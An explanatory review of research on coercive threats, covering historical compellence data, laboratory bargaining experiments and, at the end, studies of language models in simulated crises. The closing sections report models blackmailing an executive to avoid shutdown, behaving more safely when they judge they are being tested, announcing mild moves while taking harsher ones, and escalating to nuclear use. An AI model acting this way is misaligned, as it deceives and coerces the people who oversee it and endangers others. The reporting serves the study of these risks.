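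A threat counts as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demands. The American threat against Iraq over its occupation of Kuwait in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, even though the American-led coalition later expelled the Iraqi army. Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes.

| Episodes | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
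| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other episodes | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did neither | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

The first two rows fit Sechser's theory but do not test its central claim, because the data set records the type of each demand but not its size. Strong states may have failed because they demanded more, or because they threatened more stubborn targets.

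Sechser suggests that the last four rows count against the view that public threats by democracies are better signals than military preparations. This evidence is also weak, because a state that mobilises may care more about the dispute, and whether a state is a democracy is a poor measure of the audience costs its leader faces.

### Whether nuclear weapons help to compel

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the same data to argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for compellence. They can destroy a city but cannot capture territory intact or rescue hostages. Using them would also bring a severe international reaction, and a coercer's survival is rarely at stake, so the target has reason to doubt that the coercer would use them.

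Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. By this standard, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. After they adjusted for the stakes, conventional power and past conflicts, the estimated probability of success was 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for others, a difference that could be due to chance. Nuclear challengers were also about as likely as others to make a show of force (78% against 74%), although under the theory of brinkmanship they should take more risks.

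Other political scientists think nuclear superiority does help. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found in 2009 that states were more likely to prevail in a crisis if they had nuclear weapons and their opponent did not. In 2013, Matthew Kroenig found that when both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with more was more likely to win. They argue that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, and that its opponent knows this even if nobody mentions the weapons.

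Both studies used a data set of international crises, about 85% of which contain no coercive threat. The data set lists the 1964 Congo hostage crisis as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Belgian troops in American aircraft rescued the hostages and Moscow objected, but the United States had not demanded anything from the Soviet Union. Such cases are poor evidence that nuclear powers' threats work, though they may show that nuclear powers get their way in world affairs.

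Sechser and Fuhrmann's data has a different limitation, which is that it contains few nuclear threats. According to Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed challengers in that data involved any nuclear threat. The data also includes South Africa's threats against its neighbours for supporting African National Congress rebels, in which nuclear weapons probably played no part. The results therefore show that owning nuclear weapons does not make ordinary threats more successful, but they provide little evidence about whether threats to use nuclear weapons work.

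Downes and Glaser found only ten compellent threats since 1945 that were backed by an explicit or implied threat of nuclear attack. They judge that three succeeded: the American threat to keep bombing Japan in August 1945, the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. The nuclear threat need not have been the only reason the target gave in. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France withdrew their troops after the Soviet Union threatened them with rockets, but Downes and Glaser think they very probably withdrew for other reasons.

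One explanation for this mixed record depends on whether the target expected the nuclear threat. A target that knows it might face one and still enters the crisis is likely to be determined to resist, so the nuclear balance no longer predicts who will give way. A nuclear advantage should help more when the threat is a surprise. Japan, for example, did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had expected to place his missiles in Cuba before anyone noticed. Two of the four threats with an element of surprise succeeded, compared with one of the other six. This fits the theory, but there are so few cases that one different outcome in either group would change the comparison.

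Downes and Glaser disagree with Kroenig about whether the number of weapons matters. They argue that if each side can already destroy everything the other values, a larger arsenal adds nothing, and the side that cares more about the dispute has the advantage.

### When the target also needs a promise

A threat often works without any promise of restraint. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, modelled when threats and promises are each necessary. In the earlier example of public pledges, one leader's pledge was enough to win 0.6 of the territory. The other state did not need a promise that it would then be left in peace, because attacking would have been worth only 0.3 to the leader's state.

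In their model, an assurance is necessary only if war would follow without it. This happens when the sides place too little value on compromises, or when power is about to shift. In the earlier two-period example, the declining state B attacked because its rival A would later be strong enough to demand 0.9 of the good. B expected 1.3 from war and A expected 0.5. If A instead let B keep the whole good for now and publicly promised to leave it 0.4 in the second period, B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, so both would prefer this to war. A could later gain 0.3 by breaking the promise, so B can rely on it only if A's leader would lose more than 0.3 by breaking it.

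Kydd and McManus assume that the public punishes leaders who break assurances. Respondents in the survey by Levy and colleagues did so, but they punished leaders who backed out of a threat more, so assurances may be harder to make binding than threats.

A promise to make no further demands may also be false. In September 1938, Hitler said that the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France agreed to let him have it, and six months later he occupied Prague. *Modeling threats and promises* (2023) attributes his decision not to invade in 1938 to a new belief that Britain, France and Czechoslovakia would resist. His preferences had not changed, and by 1939 he no longer expected them to resist.

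Power can also make a threat less effective, because a state that can easily punish a target for refusing can also easily punish it after it complies. In the punishment example, a 25% risk of punishment for refusing was enough to make the target comply. Suppose the threatener builds up its forces, which raises that risk to 30% but also creates a 15% risk of punishment after compliance. Refusing is now worth 40 to the target and complying only 36, so the target refuses even though the threat is more credible.

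Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) by asking a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. When China was described as more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. They found its assurances more credible if it had shown restraint towards countries that complied in the past, and they were most willing to give in when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The experiment could vary China's power while keeping the demand the same, which historical studies cannot do, but the respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake in the crisis.

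Cebul and colleagues also disagree with Sechser about why targets refuse. In Sechser's model, a weak target fights to look tough and so reduce later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a target more often refuses because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, and would rather keep what it has in the meantime. A believable promise of restraint would help in either case.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, studied how four countries responded to pressure over their nuclear weapons programmes: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Targets often face several demands at once and fear that meeting one will not end the punishment for the others. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting one brings some relief. Targets may also fear that another country, or a faction in the coercer's own government, will punish them anyway, so the coercer has to show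 that it can control both. A government may also worry that admitting to a secret programme will provoke new threats. The coercer can reduce this fear by showing that it already knows about the programme.

### When a rational side makes no threat

As Zhang (2019), in *Cautious Bully*, pointed out, scholars have paid much more attention to whether coercion works than to when states choose it. The models in this and earlier sections imply that a rational side will make no threat in several situations:

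- The target would give way without one.
- The target knows that fighting would leave the threatener worse off than it is now, and the threatener has no affordable way to commit itself.
- The target is too likely to refuse. A threatener that had bound itself in the punishment example needed at least a 56% chance of compliance.
- The target would not believe any promise to leave it alone afterwards.
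- A warning would let the target prepare, or would turn it into a lasting enemy.
- The state can take what it wants without asking. Egypt and Syria made no demand before they attacked Israel in 1973.

### How the missing cases distort success rates

A success rate covers only the threats that states chose to make, so it can give a misleading picture of power. For example, a strong state and a weak one might each have 100 disputes. Sixty of the strong state's opponents give way before it says anything. It threatens the other 40, who are the most stubborn, and 12 of them comply. Nobody gives way to the weak state in advance. It threatens only the 20 opponents it thinks are most likely to comply, and 12 do. The weak state's threats have a success rate of 60%, compared with 30% for the strong state's, even though the strong state gets its way in 72 disputes and the weak state in only 12.

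| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions without a threat | 60 | 0 |
| Threats made | 40 | 20 |
| Successful threats | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate of threats | 30% | 60% |
| Disputes in which it gets its way | 72 | 12 |

The weak state's threats succeed twice as often as the strong state's, even though the strong state gets its way six times as often. These success rates are close to the actual rates for challengers that outspent their targets and those that did not, so selection alone could produce the pattern that Sechser attributes to larger demands.

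Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether selection could hide a benefit of nuclear weapons, since nuclear states might fail because they take on harder disputes. If so, their demands should more often have concerned territory or leadership, which targets care about most. Only 51% of their demands did, compared with 72% for other challengers. Several of their failures involved demands that the target could have met with little harm to its security, such as the 1979 demand that Iran release American hostages. Sechser and Fuhrmann also jointly estimated the chance that a state would make a threat and the chance that the threat would succeed, and again found no nuclear advantage. These checks make selection a less likely explanation, but they don't measure how determined each target was.

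Downes and Glaser doubt that many governments have made concessions just because they expected a nuclear threat. A target would usually do better to wait, since the threat might never come and the target could still give in if it did. This argument is weaker for conventional power, because a small country may routinely avoid policies that would anger a powerful neighbour, and its restraint would not appear in any record of crises.

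Researchers could collect better data by starting with disagreements instead of threats. For every disputed border, for example, they could record each year whether the challenger did nothing, made a threat, attacked without warning or received a concession. This would show when states won concessions without an open threat and when they decided not to make one, at least where governments had stated their claims openly.

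Researchers would also need to measure the size of each demand. If Sechser is right, stronger states demand more but are more likely than weaker states to succeed when both make the same demand. If stronger states failed more often even with equal demands, the cause would more likely be that targets are stubborn or distrust the stronger state's assurances. Records of what targets' leaders told each other could help separate these two explanations.

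Even this data would leave some doubt, because states that build powerful armed forces differ from others in many ways. Sechser and Fuhrmann note that a definitive test would require giving nuclear weapons to some challengers at random and keeping everything else the same, which is possible only in an experiment with imaginary states.

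## What laboratory crisis games show

Historical records seldom show whether a signal worked or whether the state that sent it was going to fight anyway. In a laboratory, researchers can assign power, resolve and information at random, pay players according to how well they do, and compare their choices with the game's equilibrium. Most players are students, and the stakes are usually a few dollars.

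### Private information and commitment problems

Private information and commitment problems, Fearon's two explanations for war, often occur together in real crises, so their effects are hard to separate. Quek varied them separately in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). People fought much more often when there was a commitment problem. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference to how often they fought.

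The commitment problem therefore mattered more than private information in these experiments. But a coming shift in power may already have given the players enough reason to fight, in which case private information would have had little further effect. Private information could still matter when power is stable, as it does in the take-it-or-leave-it game.

In many repeated games, a longer future makes cooperation easier. But a commitment problem should get worse when the two sides expect to deal with each other for longer, because the declining side has more future bargaining to fear. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this prediction with 72 students, who earned $10 plus $1 per point.

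In each period, one player offered the other a share of a good worth 1. If the responder refused, a lottery gave one of them the whole good for that period and all later ones, and each paid 0.2. The responder had a 70% chance of winning in the first period but only 30% after that. After each period, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half the students and a 70% chance for the other half.

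In the longer game, fighting at once is worth 2.13 to the responder. Even if offered the whole good now, the responder would get only 1.56 by accepting, including the small shares it could expect later, so it should refuse every first offer. In the shorter game, the responder should accept any first offer of at least 0.73. Each student played the full set of opponents twice. The table shows how often responders refused first offers.

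| First offers refused | Shorter game | Longer game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time through | 35% | 61% |

The overall difference in the second half of the experiment, 12 percentage points, could be due to chance, but the difference for generous offers is much clearer. A separate experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, based on another model, also found more conflict when the future was longer.

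In both games, play was far from the equilibrium. Students in the longer game accepted about four in ten of the generous offers, although the model implies they should have refused them all. In the shorter game, students fought about half the time, though the model predicts no fighting. They fought partly because the offers were too small, averaging 0.63 even in the second half. But students also turned down a third of the offers of at least 0.7, most of which they probably should have accepted.

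Tingley attributes the growing difference between the two games to learning. Learning explains the longer game well, but in the shorter game, refusals of generous offers also rose with experience, moving play further from the equilibrium.

In a later experiment on shifting power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated such wars if the rising side's first offer was large enough. This result fits Powell's condition, since the two sides have more to share when they avoid a costlier war. It also suggests that they can fail to settle because the rising side offers too little, even when a larger offer would have kept the peace.

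### Reputation in repeated play

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had students play a version of the reputation game. Each defender faced either four or eight possible challengers in turn, and each challenger could see how the defender had treated earlier ones. A third of the defenders were committed, meaning they earned more by fighting than by giving way. The others earned 160 points for giving way to a challenger and 70 for fighting, so they had reason to fight only if it would deter later challengers.

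With eight challengers, even uncommitted defenders would fight the early ones in equilibrium, so the early challengers stay away. With only four, a reputation for fighting is worth less, so uncommitted defenders should give way more often from the start, and challengers should test them sooner.

Reputations did deter challengers, who were significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had backed down before. But defenders fought too rarely at the start, when a reputation was most valuable, and too often near the end, when few challengers remained. Early on, defenders with four challengers also fought as often as those with eight. The students seem to have understood that their past conduct mattered, but not how much a reputation was worth at each stage. Tingley and Walter suggest that some players cared about things other than profit and that others never fully understood the game,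 even after practice.

These results do not settle the dispute with Press over whether leaders judge threats by past behaviour. Every challenger in the game faced the same choice and could see the defender's full record, and governments are seldom in that position.

### Threats that cost nothing

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Tingley and Walter added messages to the game with eight challengers. The students first played five times without messages. Each defender then had to tell each challenger privately whether it would fight. Later challengers could not see the message, so a defender lost nothing by bluffing. In equilibrium, every defender threatens to fight and the challengers learn nothing from the threats.

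Defenders threatened 91% of the time, but the threats still deterred entry. Without messages, 83% of first challengers entered, compared with 38% of those who received a threat. The effect disappeared after the second challenger, when more of the defender's record was visible. Uncommitted defenders were about 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first challenger after threatening it, although this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

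The challengers who believed these threats had some reason to do so. The first challenger should stay away even without a message, because an uncommitted defender has good reason to fight it. The threats therefore moved both sides closer to the equilibrium. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may have shown that the defender understood the game. Some defenders may also have disliked breaking their word.

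The experiment had only 16 challengers. All played without messages first, so experience could explain part of the change, but this seems unlikely for the challengers, whose behaviour had hardly changed over the five earlier rounds.

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) ran a larger test with 294 participants, who earned about $24 on average. The first player either shares $20 on terms the second player likes or grabs an extra $10. After a grab, the second player can accept what is left or punish, which leaves both with nothing. In one version, sharing gives the first player $7 and the second $13, while an accepted grab gives them $17 and $3. A second player who cares only about money would always accept, so the first player should always grab.

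In half the sessions, the second player could send a free message, which raised the rate of sharing from 41% to 58%. The next table gives the results for the simplest form of the game. The critical risk is the first player's, and complying means sharing.

| What punishing costs the second player | Critical risk | Grabs punished, without and with messages | First player shares, without and with messages |
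|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 53% | 65%, 50% | 68%, 85% |
| $2 | 56% | 48%, 50% | 65%, 75% |
| $3 | 59% | 38%, 31% | 35%, 63% |
| $4 | 63% | 23%, 24% | 14%, 35% |
| $5 | 67% | 8%, 20% | 8%, 25% |

When punishment cost only $1, first players had good reason to fear it even without a threat. In nearly all the other cases, they would have earned more on average by grabbing. With messages and a $3 cost, for example, 63% shared and received $7, although grabbing would have earned them almost $12 on average at the observed rate of punishment.

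These rates may understate the danger. Players who received the most convincing threats probably shared, so nobody saw whether the second players would have carried out those threats. But Dufwenberg and colleagues also asked both players about their beliefs and plans. Messages raised first players' average estimate of the chance of punishment from 41% to 60%, while second players' estimate of the chance that they would punish rose only from 38% to 45%. First players therefore took threats more seriously than second players' plans justified.

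Second players punished 43% of grabs after making a threat and 18% after sending some other message. People who already intended to punish had more reason to threaten, so this 25-point gap does not measure the effect of making a threat. The increase in planned punishment from 38% to 45% is a better guide because it compares randomly assigned groups.

### Anger as a commitment device

Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the results to anger. In their model, a player's frustration is the gap between what they expected to get and the best outcome still available. A frustrated player is willing to give up money to reduce the other player's payoff.

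Take the version in which sharing would give the second player $13 and a grab leaves $3. A player who expected the other to share has a frustration of 10. Accepting the grab is then worth

3 − *θ* × 10 × 17,

where 17 is what the other player would keep and *θ* measures how strongly frustration turns into anger. Punishing is worth 0, so the player punishes if *θ* is greater than about 0.018. A player who expected a grab all along is not frustrated and accepts the $3.

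A threat can therefore make itself credible. If the second player thinks the first player believes the threat, the second expects the first to share. A grab then makes the second player angrier, and so more willing to carry out the threat. Schelling's devices change what the threatener can do or would lose by backing down, but here the threat changes only what the threatener expects.

An earlier draft of the paper, *Threats* (2019), gives some evidence for this mechanism. Second players who were more confident that the first player would share were more likely to punish a grab, even after controlling for whether they had made a threat. But the researchers did not assign these expectations at random. A direct test could vary what second players learn about how often others share, without changing the payoffs or the messages.

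Other experiments have found that threats have less effect when they cost nothing to make. The draft cites a study by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson in which players had five opportunities to carry out a threat and did so only once. In another experiment, threats raised contributions to a shared fund but became less effective when repeated. Tingley and Walter cite a bargaining experiment in which messages made little difference, and another in which players gained by lying at first but their opponents later punished them for it.

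### Binding commitments and costly signals

People also make less use of binding commitments than theory predicts. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let responders commit beforehand to rejecting certain proposals. When only the responder can commit, the responder has the advantage the proposer usually has, because a proposer who cares only about money should accept even a very small share. Responders did commit themselves, but they demanded less than theory predicts and less than proposers do in the ordinary game.

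When signallers used sunk costs in Quek's experiments, the targets did not yield as the signallers expected, possibly because the logic of sunk costs does not come naturally to people. Quek notes that policymakers rarely mention this logic when they send costly signals.

*Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) found that people trusted promises more often when the sender had put more effort into them, although these senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, the recipients did not think that promises made with more effort were more reliable. They may have been rewarding the effort rather than drawing a conclusion about the sender.

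A signal's credibility also depends on whether it is meant to be hostile or conciliatory. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people saw the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If governments react in the same way, a state would find it easier to make a threat believable than a promise of restraint.

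Free threats strongly influenced people in some of these experiments, while sunk costs influenced them less than the senders expected. The games and payoffs differed, so these results do not show that words work better than money. Researchers could compare the two by using one game and randomly assigning threateners to send a free message, pay in advance or face a penalty for bluffing. They would need to measure how often targets yield and how often threateners follow through.

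### What students can tell us about leaders

The survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon also covered the Israeli public, who responded to both signals much as the members of parliament did. Differences among the politicians had more to do with their general views on foreign policy than with their military or political experience.

This suggests that ordinary people can be a reasonable guide to how leaders interpret tied hands and sunk costs. But the survey measured only how resolved a leader seemed, and respondents did not have to choose between yielding and resisting. A target may notice a signal, as the politicians did, and still refuse to yield, as Quek's players did.

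Elites and the public do not always respond alike. In the British surveys, automating a nuclear threat made it more credible to the public but not to members of Parliament. Tingley also cites research suggesting that students and military officers look for different information when making decisions about a conflict. Such gaps may be larger for unfamiliar technology than for troop movements and public warnings, though two surveys are too few to establish this.

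Small stakes are a less serious problem than they seem, because the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. But players have little reason to think hard when mistakes are cheap. In the longer version of Tingley's game, a responder who accepted the whole good instead of fighting lost only about 57 cents on average.

Small stakes also make it easier to act on anger. Without messages, players in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues punished 65% of grabs when this cost them $1 and only 8% when it cost them $5. Part of the drop may reflect fairness, since the $5 version also left the second player a larger share. Still, a leader's anger would have to be very strong to make a threat of nuclear war credible.

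Experience with an opponent probably matters more than the size of the stakes. Threats that cost nothing to make deterred challengers mainly when they knew nothing about the defender. Governments in a crisis have usually dealt with each other for years, so such threats should deter less between old rivals than between new leaders. Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in strategic skill about as much as students do, but their experiment cannot show this.

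Experience would not necessarily make leaders more peaceful. Tingley also ran the longer game with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse the first offer, although the 95% interval ran from −5 to 25 points. If the effect is real, understanding a commitment problem better makes people more likely to fight.

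## Language models as players in simulated crises

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers can run one through the same simulated crisis hundreds of times and read its stated reasons, which would be expensive or impossible with students. The models make threats readily, and some of their choices fit bargaining theory, but their behaviour changes a great deal with the rules and instructions they receive.

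*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) was one of the first such studies. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, controlled countries in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. These models are long obsolete, but newer ones have shown some of the same behaviour.

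*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game, which makes the results easier to compare with theory. In each round, two agents each chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Attacking alone was the best outcome for an agent and being attacked while doing nothing was the worst, but both agents preferred peace to a mutual attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games under each set of rules.

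| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% |

When both agents know which round is the last, reasoning backward from it, as in the chain-store paradox, gives each a reason to attack at once. The models' reasoning included this argument, yet the first attack came after 1.7 rounds on average. Messages made war less likely even though they were not binding, much as free messages influenced the students. The models' training data probably included many textbook accounts of such games, so they may have been repeating a familiar answer.

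### Payne's nuclear crisis game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of threats between models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Actions at the nuclear level, including warnings, had a 5% to 15% chance of turning out more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

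| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was harsher than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was milder than announced | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

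GPT-5.2 bluffed more often than Claude, which was more likely to act more harshly than it had announced. Claude's severe actions usually followed milder announcements, which Payne interprets as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The pattern comes partly from grouping turns by the action taken, because a turn in which a model announces a nuclear strike but holds back is grouped with the mild actions. But hiding resolve can be rational when surprise is valuable, as it was for Japan in 1904.

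Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategic asset. This is weaker evidence of strategy than it seems, because the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats against cities. The first figure may slightly overstate actual use, because threats against cities rank above a battlefield strike and so count toward it. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme actions to that level.

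The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 241 of them by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but the measure is a poor test of deterrence. It counts a threat as a failure if the opponent stays at the same level, which may be all the threatening side wanted. Opponents might have de-escalated just as often without a threat. After an action at the level of nuclear use, opponents de-escalated only 14% to 18% of the time, depending on how Payne counted.

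### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or on 6.9% of moves.

Bargaining theory predicts that a side facing a costly defeat will accept a settlement that leaves it better off. In Payne's game, however, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner. A game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit, but not in an agreement. The models were also told that backing down would cost a leader allies or encourage new challengers. A model trying to win therefore had little reason to concede. The results show that the risk of nuclear war did not stop the models from pursuing victory, but they provide little evidence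 about whether the models would accept a compromise that benefited both sides.

The scoring also rewarded nuclear use. Threats to destroy cities gained much more territory once one side had taken an action at the level of nuclear use. The models did not see the numerical values of their actions, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

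In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini came to predict restraint. On the 19th turn, with defeat close, GPT-5.2 ordered several battlefield nuclear strikes, but an accident turned them into full nuclear war. In another game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

This is roughly what theory predicts. A player that expects many more turns can hold back now and still recover later, and it has a reputation to protect. Neither reason for restraint applies on the last turn, and a player that is about to lose everything risks little by gambling.

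Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, made GPT-5.2 usually reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, including one in which the model's government faced overthrow and another in which an enemy seemed about to launch a nuclear attack. Either danger could have encouraged escalation without a deadline.

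### Model, training text or game

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points to the texts that models learn from. Writers on nuclear strategy have said much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly overstate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private.

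In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red extra battlefield nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

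They ran each version only a few times, so the difference could be partly chance. Their games also differed from Payne's in whether models could freely choose their goals and their moves, and they do not know which of these mattered more. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying each feature separately. If the model escalated only when it had an assigned goal, the results of earlier studies would mostly reflect the rules of their games.

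Other results also suggest that escalation is not inevitable. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a separate simulation in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in a stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes to a model's set-up showed promise in reducing escalation in a 14-day wargame. That experiment used a small model without safety training, so the changes might have less effect on models that are already more restrained.

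### The nuclear benchmark of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, announced a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers in all.

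The eight models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Newer versions have since replaced at least the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or they could threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats appeared in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The rates of nuclear use look much lower than Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from counting single answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, so a 2% chance of nuclear use on each move would lead to at least one use in nearly half of all games. The rest could come from the pressure of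 an escalating opponent, which the benchmark's single questions leave out.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Unlike a player in a crisis bargaining model, whose type is fixed, a language model can seem resolved in one run and unresolved in the next, so even its operator may not know whether it would follow through on a threat.

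The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may reflect their actual policies, since models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

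*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, found a similar effect. Models had to decide whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians by destroying an enemy missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If Sonnet behaved the same way when carrying out threats, its threats would be far more credible to a Chinese target than to an American one.

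*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that, in a game where launching a nuclear weapon was always the best move, some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models also refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use but went ahead when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Models may therefore be more willing to make threats in a wargame than when the request looks real.

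### Threats that models make for themselves

In the crisis games, researchers told the models to lead or advise a country. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether models would also threaten people without being asked. It gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair.

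Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Developers have since replaced all these models. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and at the time it knew of no similar case in real use.

A model about to be shut down has little left to lose, unlike the unresolved threatener in the crisis game, so its threat is easier to believe. But the test measured only whether the model made the threat, not whether it would have exposed the affair after a refusal.

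In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that the threats were not just role-play, and that a model can look safer in a test it recognises.

Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards do not resort to blackmail in this test. This is a large improvement, but the scenario is now well known and newer models can often recognise artificial tests, so good behaviour in unfamiliar situations would be stronger evidence. Fitoussi reports that in the informal test of November 2026, Grok would drag its country into a war rather than be switched off.

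### What simulations reveal about deployed agents

These studies show that language models can make threats, misstate their intentions and take account of an opponent's reputation, but not how often a deployed agent would do so. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model it is built on, and needs separate testing. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that governments should not base plans or crisis decisions on wargames with language models unless someone has made an auditable case that this is safe. In some of these games, a model also decides what happens after each move, so its errors can affect both the players' choices and the results.

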